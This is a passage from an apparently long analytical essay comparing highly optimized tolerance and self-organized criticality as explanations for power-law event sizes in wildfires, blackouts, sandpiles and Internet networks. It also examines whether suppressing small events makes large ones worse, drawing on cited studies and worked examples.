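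2. Repeat this for every possible threshold. Keep the one for which the fitted curve and the data are closest, measured by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.
3. Generate a few thousand artificial records from the fitted law, fit each in the same way, and measure its gap. The share of artificial records with a larger gap than the real one is the p-value. If it is 0.1 or less, reject the power law.
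4. Compare the power law with rival curves by how probable each makes the data, and check whether the difference could be due to chance.

A high p-value here counts in favor of the power law, whereas researchers usually look for a low one. Clauset and his co-authors applied the procedure to 24 data sets that others had thought might follow power laws. The table shows their results for disasters and similar events.

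| Events | Number in the record | Number above the threshold | Cumulative exponent | p | Does a power law with a cut-off fit clearly better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US blackouts, 1984–2002 | 211 | 59 | 1.3 ± 0.3 | 0.62 | No |
| Wars, 1816–1980 | 115 | 70 | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 0.20 | No |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 | 9,101 | 547 | 1.4 ± 0.2 | 0.68 | No |
| Solar flares, 1980–1989 | 12,773 | 1,711 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 1.00 | Yes |
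| Wildfires on US federal land, 1986–1996 | 203,785 | 521 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 0.05 | Yes |
| California earthquakes, 1910–1992 | 19,302 | 11,697 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.00 | Yes |

The data on wildfires and earthquakes fail the test for a power law. The data on blackouts, wars and terrorist attacks pass, but a log-normal distribution fits each of them about as well. Of the 24 data sets, only the word counts in *Moby Dick* fit a power law well and every alternative badly.

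Small samples also pass the test more easily. In Clauset and colleagues' trials, the test couldn't reject a power law for log-normal or exponential samples of 100 or fewer, so a pass based on 59 blackouts is weak support for a power law. The wildfire row seems to mix units, since it lists a threshold of 6,324 acres but a largest fire of only 4,121. The fitted tail also contains only about one fire in 400.

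The cut-off in the fire record has simpler explanations than COLD, in which a risk-averse designer limits the size of the largest events. A fire can't burn more land than is available to it, and the self-organized criticality model of a regrowing forest also has a largest fire size, which depends on how rare lightning is.

Even a perfect power law would not identify its cause, because many different mechanisms produce power laws. Clauset and his co-authors therefore ended by asking for tests of the proposed mechanisms themselves.

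### Wildfires: two models for the same catalogues

Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (1998), in *Forest fires*, found that the areas of real fires follow power laws over many orders of magnitude, and that a simple self-organized critical model of a forest behaves similarly. They concluded that the record of small and medium fires can be used to estimate the risk of large ones, as seismologists already did for earthquakes. Their four catalogues covered 4,284 fires on land of the US Fish and Wildlife Service, 164 in Alaska, 298 around Canberra, and 120 large fires in the western United States between 1150 and 1960, known from tree rings.

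Doyle and Carlson used the same catalogues to argue for HOT. The standard forest-fire model has a cumulative exponent of about 0.15, so raising the size threshold 100-fold should only halve the number of fires above it. In the catalogues, the number falls roughly tenfold, which corresponds to an exponent of 1/2. Doyle and Carlson's probability-loss-resource model gives this exponent when β is 2, the dimension of a forest. They fitted two constants, which shift the curve and set the size below which it flattens, but did not fit β. They also drew the curve for β = 3/2, which has an exponent of 2/3 and clearly missed the data.

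This comparison counts against the standard forest-fire model more than against self-organized criticality in general. Doyle and Carlson acknowledged that the model was not designed to produce correct exponents, and Grassberger's simulations later showed that its exponent isn't stable.

Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005), in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, extended the comparison. Carlson and Doyle were among the co-authors. They fitted the curve

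chance of size l or larger ∝ (C + l)^(−1/2) − (C + L)^(−1/2)

where C is the size below which the curve flattens and L is the largest possible fire. It described the four older catalogues and a fifth, from the Los Padres National Forest in California. That catalogue contains about 800 fires over 85 years, with a median of 0.8 square kilometres (km²) and a mean of 12. The 15 largest fires account for half of the burnt area.

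For Los Padres, Moritz and his co-authors set C to 0.1 km² and L to 1,000 km², close to the smallest and largest fires on record. If the catalogue starts at 0.1 km², the formula implies a median fire size of about 0.7 km² and a mean of about 14 km². The curve fits the data well for one whose exponent was fixed in advance.

The upper limit L matters for Malamud's proposal to estimate the number of large fires from the number of small ones. A pure power law that matches the small fires predicts 3.4 times as many fires above half of L as the truncated curve does, and about 20 times as many above nine tenths of L. Moritz and colleagues warned against this kind of extrapolation, partly because different factors drive small and large fires.

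The limit also helps explain why Clauset's group found a much larger exponent for wildfires, 1.2. On the truncated curve, the local exponent is 0.56 at 1% of L, 1.0 at a quarter of L and 1.7 at half of L. So a fit to only the largest fires can give an exponent well above 1/2 even if the truncated curve is correct.

The exponent may vary from place to place. According to Scientific American, Malamud and other colleagues later found a power law in more than 88,000 US wildfires, with fewer small fires for each large one in the west than in the east. The ratio could differ because the exponent differs or because the range of sizes does, since a fragmented forest leaves less room for large fires.

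### The mismatch with the exact firebreak solution

An exponent of 1/2 fits the data well, which is awkward for HOT because the exact solution of the forest with firebreaks gives 3/2 for Gaussian sparks. The difference is far too large to be measurement error. If Los Padres had an exponent of 3/2 from 0.1 km² upwards, the largest of its 800 fires would be around 9 km², but the largest on record burnt 890 km².

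The exponents 3/2 and 1/2 both come from the same best design and differ only in how much land the large patches cover. When spark locations follow a Gaussian distribution, each tenfold range of patch sizes covers the same area, which gives 3/2. An exponent of 1/2 requires each range to cover ten times as much land as the next smaller range.

Doyle and Carlson in effect gave the large patches this extra land when they fitted the data. They treated the model's probability as a probability per unit of fire size. For each pair of neighbouring sizes in the catalogue, they multiplied that probability by the gap between the two sizes, then added up the results from the largest fire down. A gap of 900 km² counts ten times as much as a gap of 90 km² under this weighting, which the optimization itself doesn't require.

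A forest with firebreaks could have that much land in large patches if the hazard fell off slowly enough. The formula for heavy-tailed hazards gives a cumulative exponent of 1/2 when the density of sparks falls as the inverse cube of the distance from a centre. The chance that a spark lands beyond some distance is then inversely proportional to that distance, and patches ten times as far out are 100 times as large. But this hazard already follows a power law with the same exponent, if each spark is measured by the area of land closer to the centre than it is. Optimization would then add nothing to the exponent, although HOT was attractive because it produced heavy tails from thin-tailed hazards.

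Manning and colleagues' explanation doesn't need such a hazard. They propose that the records mix many separate systems with scarce barriers. The 4,284 fires do come from federal wildlife land all over the United States, and Doyle and Carlson had argued that the fit needs only that departures from the best design be roughly uncorrelated from place to place. The largest Los Padres fire covered about a tenth of the forest, which suggests that barriers were scarce. This explanation seems plausible, but a fit to such a mixture doesn't show that any single forest has an optimal layout.

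The choice of dimension is also somewhat flexible. Doyle and Carlson reported that brush fires in rugged parts of California fitted β = 1, and suggested that such terrain has a lower effective dimension. Los Padres is also rugged Californian shrubland, but Moritz and his co-authors fitted it with a dimension of 2. There is a similar problem with web files. Doyle and Carlson's data from 1995 fitted an exponent of 1, while Clauset's group estimated 1.48 for web requests recorded in 1996 at a different institution, and rejected a pure power law for them. Doyle and Carlson had already argued that hyperlinks let designers divide documents more efficiently, which lowers β and makes the tail steeper. A β of about 0.68 would match 1.48, but nobody derived that number before seeing the data.

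### The same curve without optimization

Moritz and his co-authors also produced the Los Padres curve with a simulator called HFire, which calculates how fast fire spreads between cells 100 metres wide from the slope, the vegetation and the hourly weather. They ran it for 500 simulated years on the Santa Monica Mountains near Los Angeles, with eight ignitions a year and four spells of Santa Ana winds, the hot, dry winds behind the region's largest fires. A fire died out wherever it spread more slowly than about 120 metres an hour. Apart from the two largest fires, the simulated sizes matched those in Los Padres almost perfectly.

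HFire doesn't optimize anything, and its ignitions are equally likely everywhere on the landscape. In the HOT forest, an even hazard makes every patch the same size, so the spread of sizes in HFire must have another source, such as weather, terrain and the age of the vegetation. Moritz and his co-authors nevertheless saw the match as support for HOT, because they reasoned that the landscape and plants they modelled had already adapted to fire. They also wrote that the findings do not prove HOT, and that nobody knows of a selective process acting on whole ecosystems. They argued that "optimization per se is not essential" for HOT to apply, and that "organization" may be a better word. Dropping the requirement for optimization makes HOT easier to apply to a natural landscape but harder to refute.

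An even simpler model gives the exponent exactly. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* (Petrovic, Alderson and Carlson, 2012) ignores space and treats a fire as a number of burning parcels, each of which can ignite another or go out. If both happen at the same rate, the number is equally likely to rise or fall by one at each step, and the fire ends when it reaches zero. This is a random walk, and the time until it first reaches zero follows a power law with a cumulative exponent of 1/2.

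In this model, half of all fires burn only the parcel where they start, about 5.6% burn more than 100 parcels, and about 0.56% burn more than 10,000. The model includes neither a designer nor slow regrowth, but something has to keep the rate at which burning parcels ignite others equal to the rate at which they go out. If fires spread slightly too slowly, the tail of the size distribution is cut off, and if they spread faster, many fires burn everything available. Petrovic and colleagues chose rates near balance because the results resemble the data. Their model therefore shows that the exponent has several possible causes, but it doesn't explain why the rates would be balanced in real fires.

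Weather may also explain the power law in fire sizes. Boer, Sadler and colleagues (2008), in *Spatial scale invariance of southern Australian forest fires mirrors the scaling behaviour*, related it to a similar pattern in the weather events that drive fires. If the two patterns match, fire sizes may simply follow the distribution of the weather events. Povak, Hessburg and Salter (2014), in *Empirical evidence for multi-scaled controls on wildfire size distributions in California*, pointed out that this is a problem for self-organized criticality, which explains fire sizes by ignitions, earlier fires and regrowth within the forest. The largest fires often follow extreme climatic events.

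Wind is also a problem for the simplest HOT model, the probability-loss-resource model, in which events differ only in their probability and the amount of protection against them. In this model, a fire in an 80-kilometre-an-hour wind would be the same size as one that started in the same place on a calm day. The model can account for wind only if each kind of weather is treated as a separate category of disturbance, with its own share of protection.

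### Blackouts

Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole interpreted the North American blackout record as evidence of self-organized criticality, while Stubna and Fowler applied HOT to it. The record is small. The 211 US blackouts in Clauset's data affected 254,000 customers on average and 7.5 million at most, and only the 59 that affected at least 230,000 customers follow the fitted power law.

The estimated exponent of 1.3 ± 0.3 is much steeper than the sand pile's 0.15 to 0.31. It is compatible with the exact HOT solution for a plane, 1.5, and barely compatible with the resource-loss version for β = 1. On these numbers alone, HOT fits better. But nobody can get β for a power grid from a map, as one can for a forest. When a line fails, its power shifts immediately to other lines, which may be far away, so a barrier around an area doesn't contain a blackout the way a firebreak contains a fire.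 Without an independent value of β, the model can match almost any exponent. The fit also leaves out nearly three quarters of the blackouts, and the exponent of a self-organized critical model steepens near its largest events, just as the truncated fire curve does.

The test could not confidently exclude even an exponential distribution. An exponential fitted to the 59 largest blackouts would give at most about one chance in 700 of a blackout as large as the one that affected 7.5 million customers. But that is only one event, which rightly has little weight in the test.

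These uncertainties greatly affect how often an engineer should plan for a blackout that hits 75 million customers, ten times the record. The fitted power law gives about one in a century if the cumulative exponent is 1.0 and about one in 3,000 years if it is 1.6, while an exponential distribution practically rules such a blackout out. All three are consistent with the 59 events.

Data on the grid's spare capacity, faults and load would be more useful than additional data on blackout sizes. HOT implies that operators have put the most spare capacity where faults are common, and that the grid has little protection against unusual combinations of faults. If the grid had drifted to a critical state, most large blackouts would start with ordinary faults, and their size would depend on how heavily loaded the whole network was.

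### The Internet's weak points

The dispute over the Internet shows how much a description of a system's internal structure can add. Albert, Jeong and Barabási argued in 2000 that the Internet is a "scale-free" network, in which a node's number of links (its degree) follows a power law. Most nodes have few links, and a few hubs have very many. Losing nodes at random does little harm because most of them are unimportant, but an attacker who removed the hubs would break the network into pieces.

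Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, replied that this does not follow from the degrees alone. They drew four small networks with the same list of degrees but different wiring. To compare them, they multiplied the degrees at the two ends of each link and added up the products. The sum is large when well-connected nodes link to each other. Dividing it by the largest value possible for that list of degrees gives a score S between 0 and 1.

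| Network | How the researchers wired it | S |
|---|---|---|
| SFnet | Hubs linked to each other as much as possible | 1.00 |
| RNDnet | Typical of networks that grow by linking new nodes to popular ones | 0.61 |
| HOTnet | Simplified version of a real academic backbone | 0.34 |
| BADnet | Deliberately poor design, built around a chain | 0.33 |

They then calculated how much traffic each network could carry. Each pair of end users exchanged traffic in proportion to the product of their demands, along the shortest path, and no router (a device that forwards traffic) could exceed its capacity. HOTnet carried 5.76 × 10¹¹ bits per second, about 118 times SFnet's 4.89 × 10⁹. A real router can't have both very many links and very fast ones, so SFnet's hubs became bottlenecks while the rest of the network was nearly idle. HOTnet had fast routers with few links at its core and routers with many links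 at the edge, where they collected traffic from many users with slow connections. BADnet also performed poorly, so a low S doesn't guarantee a good design.

To test the claim about attacks, the researchers deleted routers one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss did the most damage, and rerouted traffic within the remaining capacity. SFnet collapsed when it lost its hubs, as Albert, Jeong and Barabási had predicted. HOTnet tolerated even the worst deletions fairly well, and after substantial damage it still carried more traffic than SFnet did intact. Its high-degree routers mattered little, because removing one cut off only some users with slow connections.

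HOTnet proves that a power law in degrees doesn't imply dangerous hubs. But Doyle and colleagues designed it for the comparison, so it can't show what the real Internet looks like. They relied on maps for that. Abilene, the backbone of the Internet2 academic network, published details of every router and link. Its core consisted of 10-gigabit links between routers in 11 US cities, with no hubs. Commercial providers keep such details private, but measurements from outside suggested the same pattern. Doyle and colleagues also doubted that the degrees of real routers follow a power law at all.

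Their case is strong for routers and weaker for the network of organizations that run them. Clauset's group tested the degrees of "autonomous systems", the separately administered networks that make up the Internet. The tail was consistent with a power law, with a cumulative exponent of 1.12 and a p of 0.29, although a power law with a cut-off fitted better. A large provider can link to thousands of other networks through many different routers, so the capacity limit that rules out hubs among routers does not apply in the same way. The router experiment doesn't show whether losing such a provider would do widespread damage.

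Doyle and his co-authors argued that the Internet's real fragility lies in its protocols, the rules that its components follow. Those rules handle a component that "fails off", or disappears. The other routers detect the gap and send traffic around it, whether an accident or an attacker caused the loss. The rules work much less well when a component "fails on" and keeps taking part while misbehaving. A worm spreads through the same connections that make the network useful, and in a denial-of-service attack the network delivers the flood of messages that disables its target.

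This closely matches the description of a robust yet fragile system, but it is an argument by example. The researchers measured the harm from deleted routers but not from hijacked ones, and they didn't show that optimization caused the weakness. Any network that forwards messages from strangers would have it, whether or not its designers had balanced their resources well.

### Observations that separate the accounts

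The Internet experiment included a test that could work on other systems. Doyle and his co-authors repeatedly picked two links at random and swapped their ends, which leaves every node's degree unchanged. HOTnet soon lost most of its performance, while SFnet barely improved. Shuffling should harm a system that depends on careful arrangement, but not a random one. *Complexity and robustness* makes this kind of structure central to HOT, which should produce "self-dissimilar" interiors that look different at different scales, whereas a system at a critical point should look alike at every scale.

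Researchers can't rearrange the trees in a real forest, but they can measure how dense the vegetation is and what shape the burned areas take. Petrovic and her co-authors say the self-organized critical model gets both wrong. Burnable land has much more vegetation than the critical density allows, and real fires leave compact scars, whereas clusters at the critical density are thin and full of holes. Carlson's group at UCSB has also used the shapes of fire scars to tell the accounts apart.

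The density of the vegetation seems to be stronger evidence than the shape of the burn scars. The regrowing forest settles at a density of about 0.41, below the critical 0.593, and it is hard to see how that could describe a closed shrubland. The number does depend on what counts as an empty cell, though, because damp ground or young growth that doesn't burn would be empty in the model and green on a map. Shape is weaker evidence because Grassberger found that most of the model forest is far above or far below the critical density. A fire in a patch well above that density leaves a fairly compact scar, so critical percolation predicts thin, broken scars more than the regrowing forest does.

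Doyle and Carlson suggested testing the accounts by dimension, since HOT predicts steeper tails in fewer dimensions and critical systems show the opposite. As evidence, they cited the steeper tails of brush fires and of later web traffic. These agree with HOT's prediction, but Doyle and Carlson inferred the lower dimension partly from the steeper tail, and the Los Padres fires didn't fit the pattern.

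HOT's most distinctive prediction is about how a system responds to a changed hazard. Moritz and his co-authors tried one such change in HFire by letting a non-native grass grow in the first years after each fire. The grass burnt easily and the fires spread it further, until most fires covered nearly the whole landscape. The size distribution became flatter, with too many large fires. As HOT predicts, a landscape adapted to its usual fires was fragile to an unfamiliar plant. But more flammable fuel would make fires larger under any of the accounts.

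Moving the ignitions, for example by building a road or a power line, would be a cleaner experiment, but it would separate the accounts only if lightning had struck evenly. In a HOT forest, sparks in a formerly quiet area would immediately cause very large fires. In a regrowing forest where lightning had struck evenly, moving the sparks would change nothing at first. But lightning rarely strikes evenly, and a regrowing forest fills up with trees wherever strikes are rare, so it would react much like the HOT forest even though nobody had designed it.

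An observer would have to look at what stops the fires to tell these two cases apart. If HOT is right, small fires where ignitions are common should repeatedly stop at the same lasting barriers, such as roads, ridges or strips of less flammable plants. If regrowth explains the pattern, they should stop at the edges of recent burns, which would move with every fire.

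## Whether suppressing small events makes large ones worse

If fires stop mainly at the edges of recent burns, a crew that puts out a small fire also prevents a burn that might have stopped a later fire. Grid operators have a similar worry about suppressing small blackouts. Three separate mechanisms could cause the suppression of small events to make large ones worse, though people usually state the worry as a single claim.

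Under accumulation, small events clear away fuel, load or stress, so stopping them lets it build up until a large event clears it all at once. Under reallocation, stopping common events uses protective resources that would otherwise guard against rare ones. Under lost information, large events need not become more frequent, but the people in charge misjudge the odds because they have fewer events to learn from.

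In self-organized criticality, systems stay in balance only because events remove what slow driving adds, so suppressing events should lead to accumulation. HOT predicts reallocation only if the resource is fixed and the design is already optimal, because a badly arranged system can improve everywhere at once. Bode's integral implies a reallocation between frequencies. None of these accounts predicts lost information, although the "hares" that Zhou and colleagues bred come close to an example of it, since they adapted to recent sparks and then burnt when a rare one fell.

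In some systems, nothing builds up between events, the protection is funded with new money, and someone records the near misses. Suppressing small events in these systems is simply a gain.

### When the load stays in the system

The regrowing forest shows accumulation most clearly. If crews immediately put out three in every four fires, chosen at random, the effect on the forest is the same as if lightning struck a quarter as often. The number of growth attempts between strikes, θ, then quadruples, for example from 1,000 to 4,000. With the densities Grassberger measured, the average fire grows from 602 trees to 2,389. Fires are a quarter as common but almost four times as large, so the total burnt area falls by less than 1%.

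Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, studied the same problem in a sand pile on a network. Every node has three neighbours, can hold two grains, and topples when a third arrives, sending one grain to each neighbour. A network has no edge for grains to fall off, so each grain that moves vanishes with a small probability ε. The controller can only influence where new grains land, by setting μ, the share of new grains that land on a full node and start a cascade.

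One toppling moves three grains and therefore loses 3ε of a grain on average. In the long run the losses must match the one grain that arrives each time, which gives

1 = 3ε × (average number of topplings per new grain)

For ε = 0.05, the average is 6.7 topplings per grain, whatever the controller does. If she lets only 5% of grains start a cascade, those cascades must average 133 topplings.

Noël and colleagues approximate the cascade sizes by a power law with a cumulative exponent of 1/2 and an exponential cut-off, a size beyond which cascades quickly become very rare. The balance of sand determines the cut-off. Solving their equation for three levels of control gives these results:

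| Grains that start a cascade | Average cascade | Cut-off | Chance per grain of 10 or more topplings | 100 or more | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 133 | 38,000 | 1.2% | 0.35% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 13 | 370 | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 6.7 | 88 | 15% | 0.64% | about 1 in 80 million |

Compared with the 50% level, strict suppression makes cascades of 100 or more topplings a quarter as common, but cascades of 1,000 or more about eight times as common. These larger cascades account for 82% of all topplings, up from 2% at the 50% level. The researchers' simulations on networks of a million nodes showed the same pattern, with a heavier tail at 5% and a thinner one at 99%.

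A controller could easily miss this because suppression works for most of the avalanche sizes she is likely to see. The extra sand also takes a long time to build up, so early results look better than later ones will.

Whether she should mind depends on how she counts losses. If harm is proportional to the number of topplings, the average harm is the same at every level of control, and suppression is worthwhile because it brings more quiet days. Noël and colleagues therefore looked at harm that grows faster than size. They counted a benefit of 1 for each uneventful grain, and a loss of 0.03 for each toppling up to 1,000 and 0.5 for each one beyond that. The best policy was then to let about 38% of grains start a cascade. When the loss grew more smoothly, in proportion to size to the power 1.3, the best share was about 24%. She should allow more small cascades when large ones do more harm.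 If grains vanish very rarely, though, even starting a cascade with nearly every grain doesn't prevent large ones.

### When someone takes the load out

The trouble in this network comes from preventing cascades without removing any sand. *Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model* (de Jongh, Járai and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller who may remove one grain from a cell of her choice, at a fixed cost, before each new grain lands. She tries to minimize the long-run average of topplings plus removal costs.

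For a row of cells whose ends lose grains, they proved which policy is best at every price. Take a row of 101 cells and measure the price in topplings:

- At a price of 1 or less, she should remove a grain every time there is one to remove.
- As the price rises, she should leave more cells alone, starting from the ends. At a price of 1,000 she should take grains only from the 13 cells in the middle.
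- Above 1,300.5 she should never intervene.

The last threshold is the average number of topplings that a grain landing on the middle cell causes in an uncontrolled pile. Grains near the ends soon fall off anyway, so removing them is wasteful. Removal avoids the drawback of suppression because a removed grain no longer has to topple its way out. The equivalent in a forest is clearing brush rather than putting out fires.

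Triggering small events on purpose is an easier alternative to removal. In *Controlling self-organized criticality in complex networks* (2013), the controller sets off avalanches at the best-connected nodes so that large ones become less likely. The researchers compared this with triggering avalanches equally often at random nodes, which is easier because nobody has to find the best-connected ones. Their earlier work on regular grids showed that setting off sites close to toppling made very large avalanches rarer. Most of this evidence comes from simulations. According to de Jongh and colleagues, researchers in a related study of deliberate triggering could compute the best strategy only for a 4-by-4 grid, because the number of possible piles grows exponentially with the number of cells.

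A network can also get rid of load by passing it to its neighbours. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) examined this in networks that resemble connected power grids. A few links to another network make a grid's own largest cascades rarer, because the neighbour absorbs excess load. With too many links, these cascades become more frequent again, partly because the neighbour sends load back. Links also lead to larger cascades across the combined system, since each one adds load as well as capacity. So an operator who reports fewer large failures may have shifted some of them to neighbouring grids.

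### Blackouts

The best-known warning about suppression comes from the group that read the North American blackout record as evidence of self-organized criticality. David Newman (not the Newman who worked on the COLD forest), Carreras and colleagues, in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* (2011), simulated a power grid in which demand grows slowly and engineers strengthen the lines that fail in blackouts. Growing demand acts like grains added to a sand pile, and strengthening lines acts like grains lost from it. The simulated grid settles into a state with blackouts of all sizes.

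The group found that mitigation can make blackouts of every size rarer while leaving the ratio of large to small ones unchanged. But some measures against small blackouts made large ones more frequent. In one test, the simulated operators could always handle an overload of a few lines but not one of many lines, which reduced the number of small blackouts and increased the number of large ones.

Suppressing small blackouts lets a backlog of upgrades accumulate, because engineers in the simulation reinforce a line only after a blackout has involved it. The result depends on that assumption. If engineers strengthened lines on a fixed schedule, or whenever a line came close to its limit, stopping small blackouts wouldn't delay upgrades or make large blackouts worse in this way. Real utilities do some of each, so the simulation probably overstates the effect, but estimating by how much would require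 data on when utilities upgrade their lines.

Demand control looks more benign. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010), a survey of communication technology for power networks, noted that little was known about whether managing demand would change the distribution of blackout sizes. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system* (2020) tested this in the same kind of simulation, adding random bursts of demand. Without control, the bursts made blackouts more frequent but smaller on average, because more blackouts led to more lines being reinforced, which left the grid less stressed. Demand control made blackouts less frequent at every burst size tested. When the bursts were large, the distribution of blackout sizes was much the same with and without control. At least in this range, preventing small blackouts did not lead to more large ones.

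The historical record can't settle the matter. The 2010 survey cites a finding by Hines and colleagues that large US blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to reduce the risk. That fits the theory that mitigation defeats itself, but it also fits growing demand, weak mitigation or a record that is too short. The record that Clauset's group tested has only 59 blackouts in its tail. If large blackouts had become a quarter less frequent halfway through, the expected counts would be about 34 in the first half and 25 in the second. A difference of that size often arises by chance.

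### Wildfires on two sides of a border

The wildfire dispute began with something close to a natural experiment on the border between California and Mexico, where chaparral, a dense evergreen shrubland, covers the hills on both sides. Crews had fought fires on the American side for decades, while fires in Baja California mostly burnt with little interference. Minnich's *Fire Mosaics in Southern California and Northern Baja California* (1983) compared the two sides using satellite images from 1972 to 1980. Minnich concluded that fire control in chaparral reduced the number of fires but not the area burnt. The remaining fires were larger and more intense, and crews could not control them in severe weather. He proposed the Baja pattern of many smaller burns as a model for prescribed burning in California.

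This is almost exactly what the regrowing forest does when crews put out three fires in four. But the two sides of the border also differ in land use and ignition patterns, and the images covered only nine years, which is short for events as rare as the largest chaparral fires.

Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais (1999), in *Reexamining Fire Suppression Impacts on Brushland Fire Regimes*, instead looked at changes over time, using California's fire records back to 1910. If suppression were making fires larger, fire sizes should have grown over the century, but they had not. The number of fires and the burnt area had not fallen either. Fires were more frequent where more people lived, and the researchers suggested that suppression had roughly cancelled out the growth in ignitions. Very large fires, such as the Santiago Canyon fire of 1889, also occurred before organized suppression existed.

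Their study also has a weakness, because it had no comparable region without firefighting. Ignitions and firefighting both increased, so each could have hidden the other's effect. The finding that large fires did not depend on old vegetation is more informative.

The dispute is mainly about whether recently burnt land stops or slows a later fire, as the accumulation argument assumes. In the model forest it always does, because a burnt cell holds no tree. In real chaparral, a fire driven by the Santa Ana winds can burn through young vegetation that would stop it on a calm day. If the patches left by small fires don't stop or slow fires in the weather that produces the largest ones, letting small fires burn gives little protection against those. For this kind of shrubland, Keeley's group seems to have the stronger argument. The case that suppression let fuel build up is much stronger for dry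 pine forests, where frequent ground fires used to clear the undergrowth.

#### Removing only the mild fires

Kreider and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change and fuel accumulation*, pointed out that suppression can make wildfires more severe even when fuel does not accumulate. Crews succeed mostly against fires that burn in mild conditions, so the fires that escape are disproportionately the extreme ones. The researchers call this the suppression bias.

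In a hypothetical example, 100 fires start, 80 in mild weather and 20 in extreme weather. Without suppression, each mild-weather fire would burn 10 hectares and each extreme-weather fire would burn 500. Crews put out 90% of the mild-weather fires and 10% of the extreme-weather fires before they spread.

| | No suppression | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fires | 100 | 26 |
| Area burnt (hectares) | 10,800 | 9,080 |
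| Average fire (hectares) | 108 | 349 |
| Share of area burnt in extreme weather | 92.6% | 99.1% |

The average fire is more than three times as large, although no fire is larger than it would have been without suppression and the total area burned has fallen. A rise in average wildfire size can therefore make suppression seem to have backfired when it has only removed the smallest fires from the average.

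The bias still harms ecosystems, because plants and animals that cope well with mild fires now meet mostly severe ones. It also slightly increases the effect of warming in the example. If warming turns ten of the mild fires into extreme ones, the burnt area rises by 45% without suppression and by 49% with it, although the suppressed landscape still burns less. In Kreider and colleagues' simulations, which ran over longer periods with more realistic weather and fuel, the burnt area under suppression grew faster than expected from fuel build-up or climate change. Over a human lifespan, the modelled effect of the bias was larger than that of either factor alone. These are simulation results, and how well they apply to real fires depends on how much more effectively crews suppress mild fires than severe ones.

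#### Lighting small fires on purpose

Prescribed burning, like deliberately triggering avalanches, uses small events to try to prevent large ones. Western Australia has practised it on a large scale for decades, and *To burn or not to burn* (Clement, Garmestani and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence. A long study linked the state's burning programme to a smaller area burnt by wildfires between 1953 and 2005. Later work suggests that climate change is making the practice less effective. Other research finds the greatest gains from managing fuel directly around houses, which costs more per hectare and is harder to organize. Frequent burning may also make some landscapes more flammable.

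They also followed a community that decided against deliberate burning. The Point Henry Peninsula, on the state's south coast, has about 2,300 hectares of dense, oily shrubs, much of which has not burnt for decades. In 2002 a fire crossed the peninsula from coast to coast in two hours and trapped its firefighters. In 2012, with another large fire nearby, the authorities declared the area indefensible. If accumulated fuel makes large fires worse, this is a strong case for small deliberate fires. But the local brigade feared losing control of them, and ecologists had found rare heathland there. The community eventually supported other ways of managing the risk.

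So accumulation can be real even where burning is the wrong remedy. The peninsula also had a network of planned firebreaks, some crossing as many as ten properties. Each owner had to maintain a segment, and many segments became overgrown.

### When crews and budgets are the limit

Fuel accumulates over years, but crews also have to choose between fires on the same afternoon. Petrovic and colleagues added crews to their model of burning parcels, in which nothing regrows, and found that suppression makes fires of every size smaller.

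The improvement can be worked out by hand when burning parcels ignite others exactly as fast as they go out by themselves. Suppose crews put out parcels at a fixed rate, σ times the rate at which one burning parcel goes out by itself. A standard result for random walks then gives a cumulative exponent of (1 + σ)/2. With σ = 1 the exponent is 1, compared with 1/2 without suppression, so fires of at least a given size become ten times rarer for every tenfold increase in that size, instead of about three times rarer. The simulations also gave steeper power laws as suppression increased. The tail stays heavy because a fixed crew matters less as a fire grows. Conditions such as wind and moisture affected the largest fires more than crew size did.

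The timing of the response matters at least as much as its strength. If crews arrive late, the effort needed to keep the risk of a runaway fire low grows roughly exponentially with the delay. Beyond some delay, extra crews make no difference, because the fire has already gone out or escaped. If a fire grows 10% faster, crews of the same strength have to reach it when it is about a tenth of the size. These results favour attacking small fires quickly, and the model includes no later penalty for doing so.

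But crews are limited, and the researchers also asked how to divide them between an established fire and a new, smaller one. A tiny new fire needs only a small share of the crews, but the best share rises steeply with the fire's size when they arrive. If the new fire is already large and burning in extreme conditions, the best choice switches abruptly to abandoning it and sending every crew to the older fire. A commander who stays with the new fire then tends to lose everything in both places. In this case, suppressing the smaller fire does make the larger one worse, because there are too few crews to fight both.

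A budget shift can be harder to notice. In the four-region example, suppose a manager moves half of region 4's share of the resource to region 1. Losses in region 1 fall from 1.8 to 1.7, and the loss from a strike on region 4 doubles from 18 to 36. The true average loss rises by 3%.

The manager's records will probably show the opposite. Region 4 receives one strike in 130, so about two in three runs of 50 strikes include none there. In such a record the average loss falls by about 3%, and the change looks like a success. The manager can repeat it the following year with the same apparent result. HOT predicts that any such shift away from the best design adds more loss than it prevents, but only someone who already knows the true hazard distribution can see this in advance.

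Suppressing small events with new resources need not make large ones worse. If the manager buys extra protection for region 1 and leaves the rest alone, losses fall in region 1 and stay the same elsewhere. So anyone who claims that fixing common failures has worsened rare ones should be able to name the resource that was moved away from the rare ones.

### What a quiet record hides

Suppose suppression works perfectly and has no side effects, so small events stop and large ones occur exactly as often as before. The system is safer, but the risk of a very large event is harder to estimate.

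If a system has 1,000 events of at least one unit each decade, and their sizes follow a power law with a cumulative exponent of 1.5, an event of 1,000 units or more happens about once in 316 years. Managers can't expect to have seen one, so they have to extrapolate from smaller events. With n events above the threshold, the standard error of the estimated exponent is about 1.5/√n.

If operators now stop every event smaller than 10 units, about 32 events remain in each decade. The table shows what she can infer from ten years of data. The last column gives the range within two standard errors.

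| What the record contains | Standard error of the exponent | Estimated time between events of 1,000 units or more |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of all 1,000 events | 0.05 | 160 to 610 years |
| Sizes of the 32 large events only | 0.27 | 26 to 3,800 years |
| Sizes of the 32 large events, and a count of the 968 stopped ones | 0.07 | 115 to 870 years |

Without the small events, the manager can't tell whether to expect a large one within her career or only once in a period longer than most cities have existed. Anyone who estimates an AI model's rare failures from a modest number of tests faces the same statistical limit.

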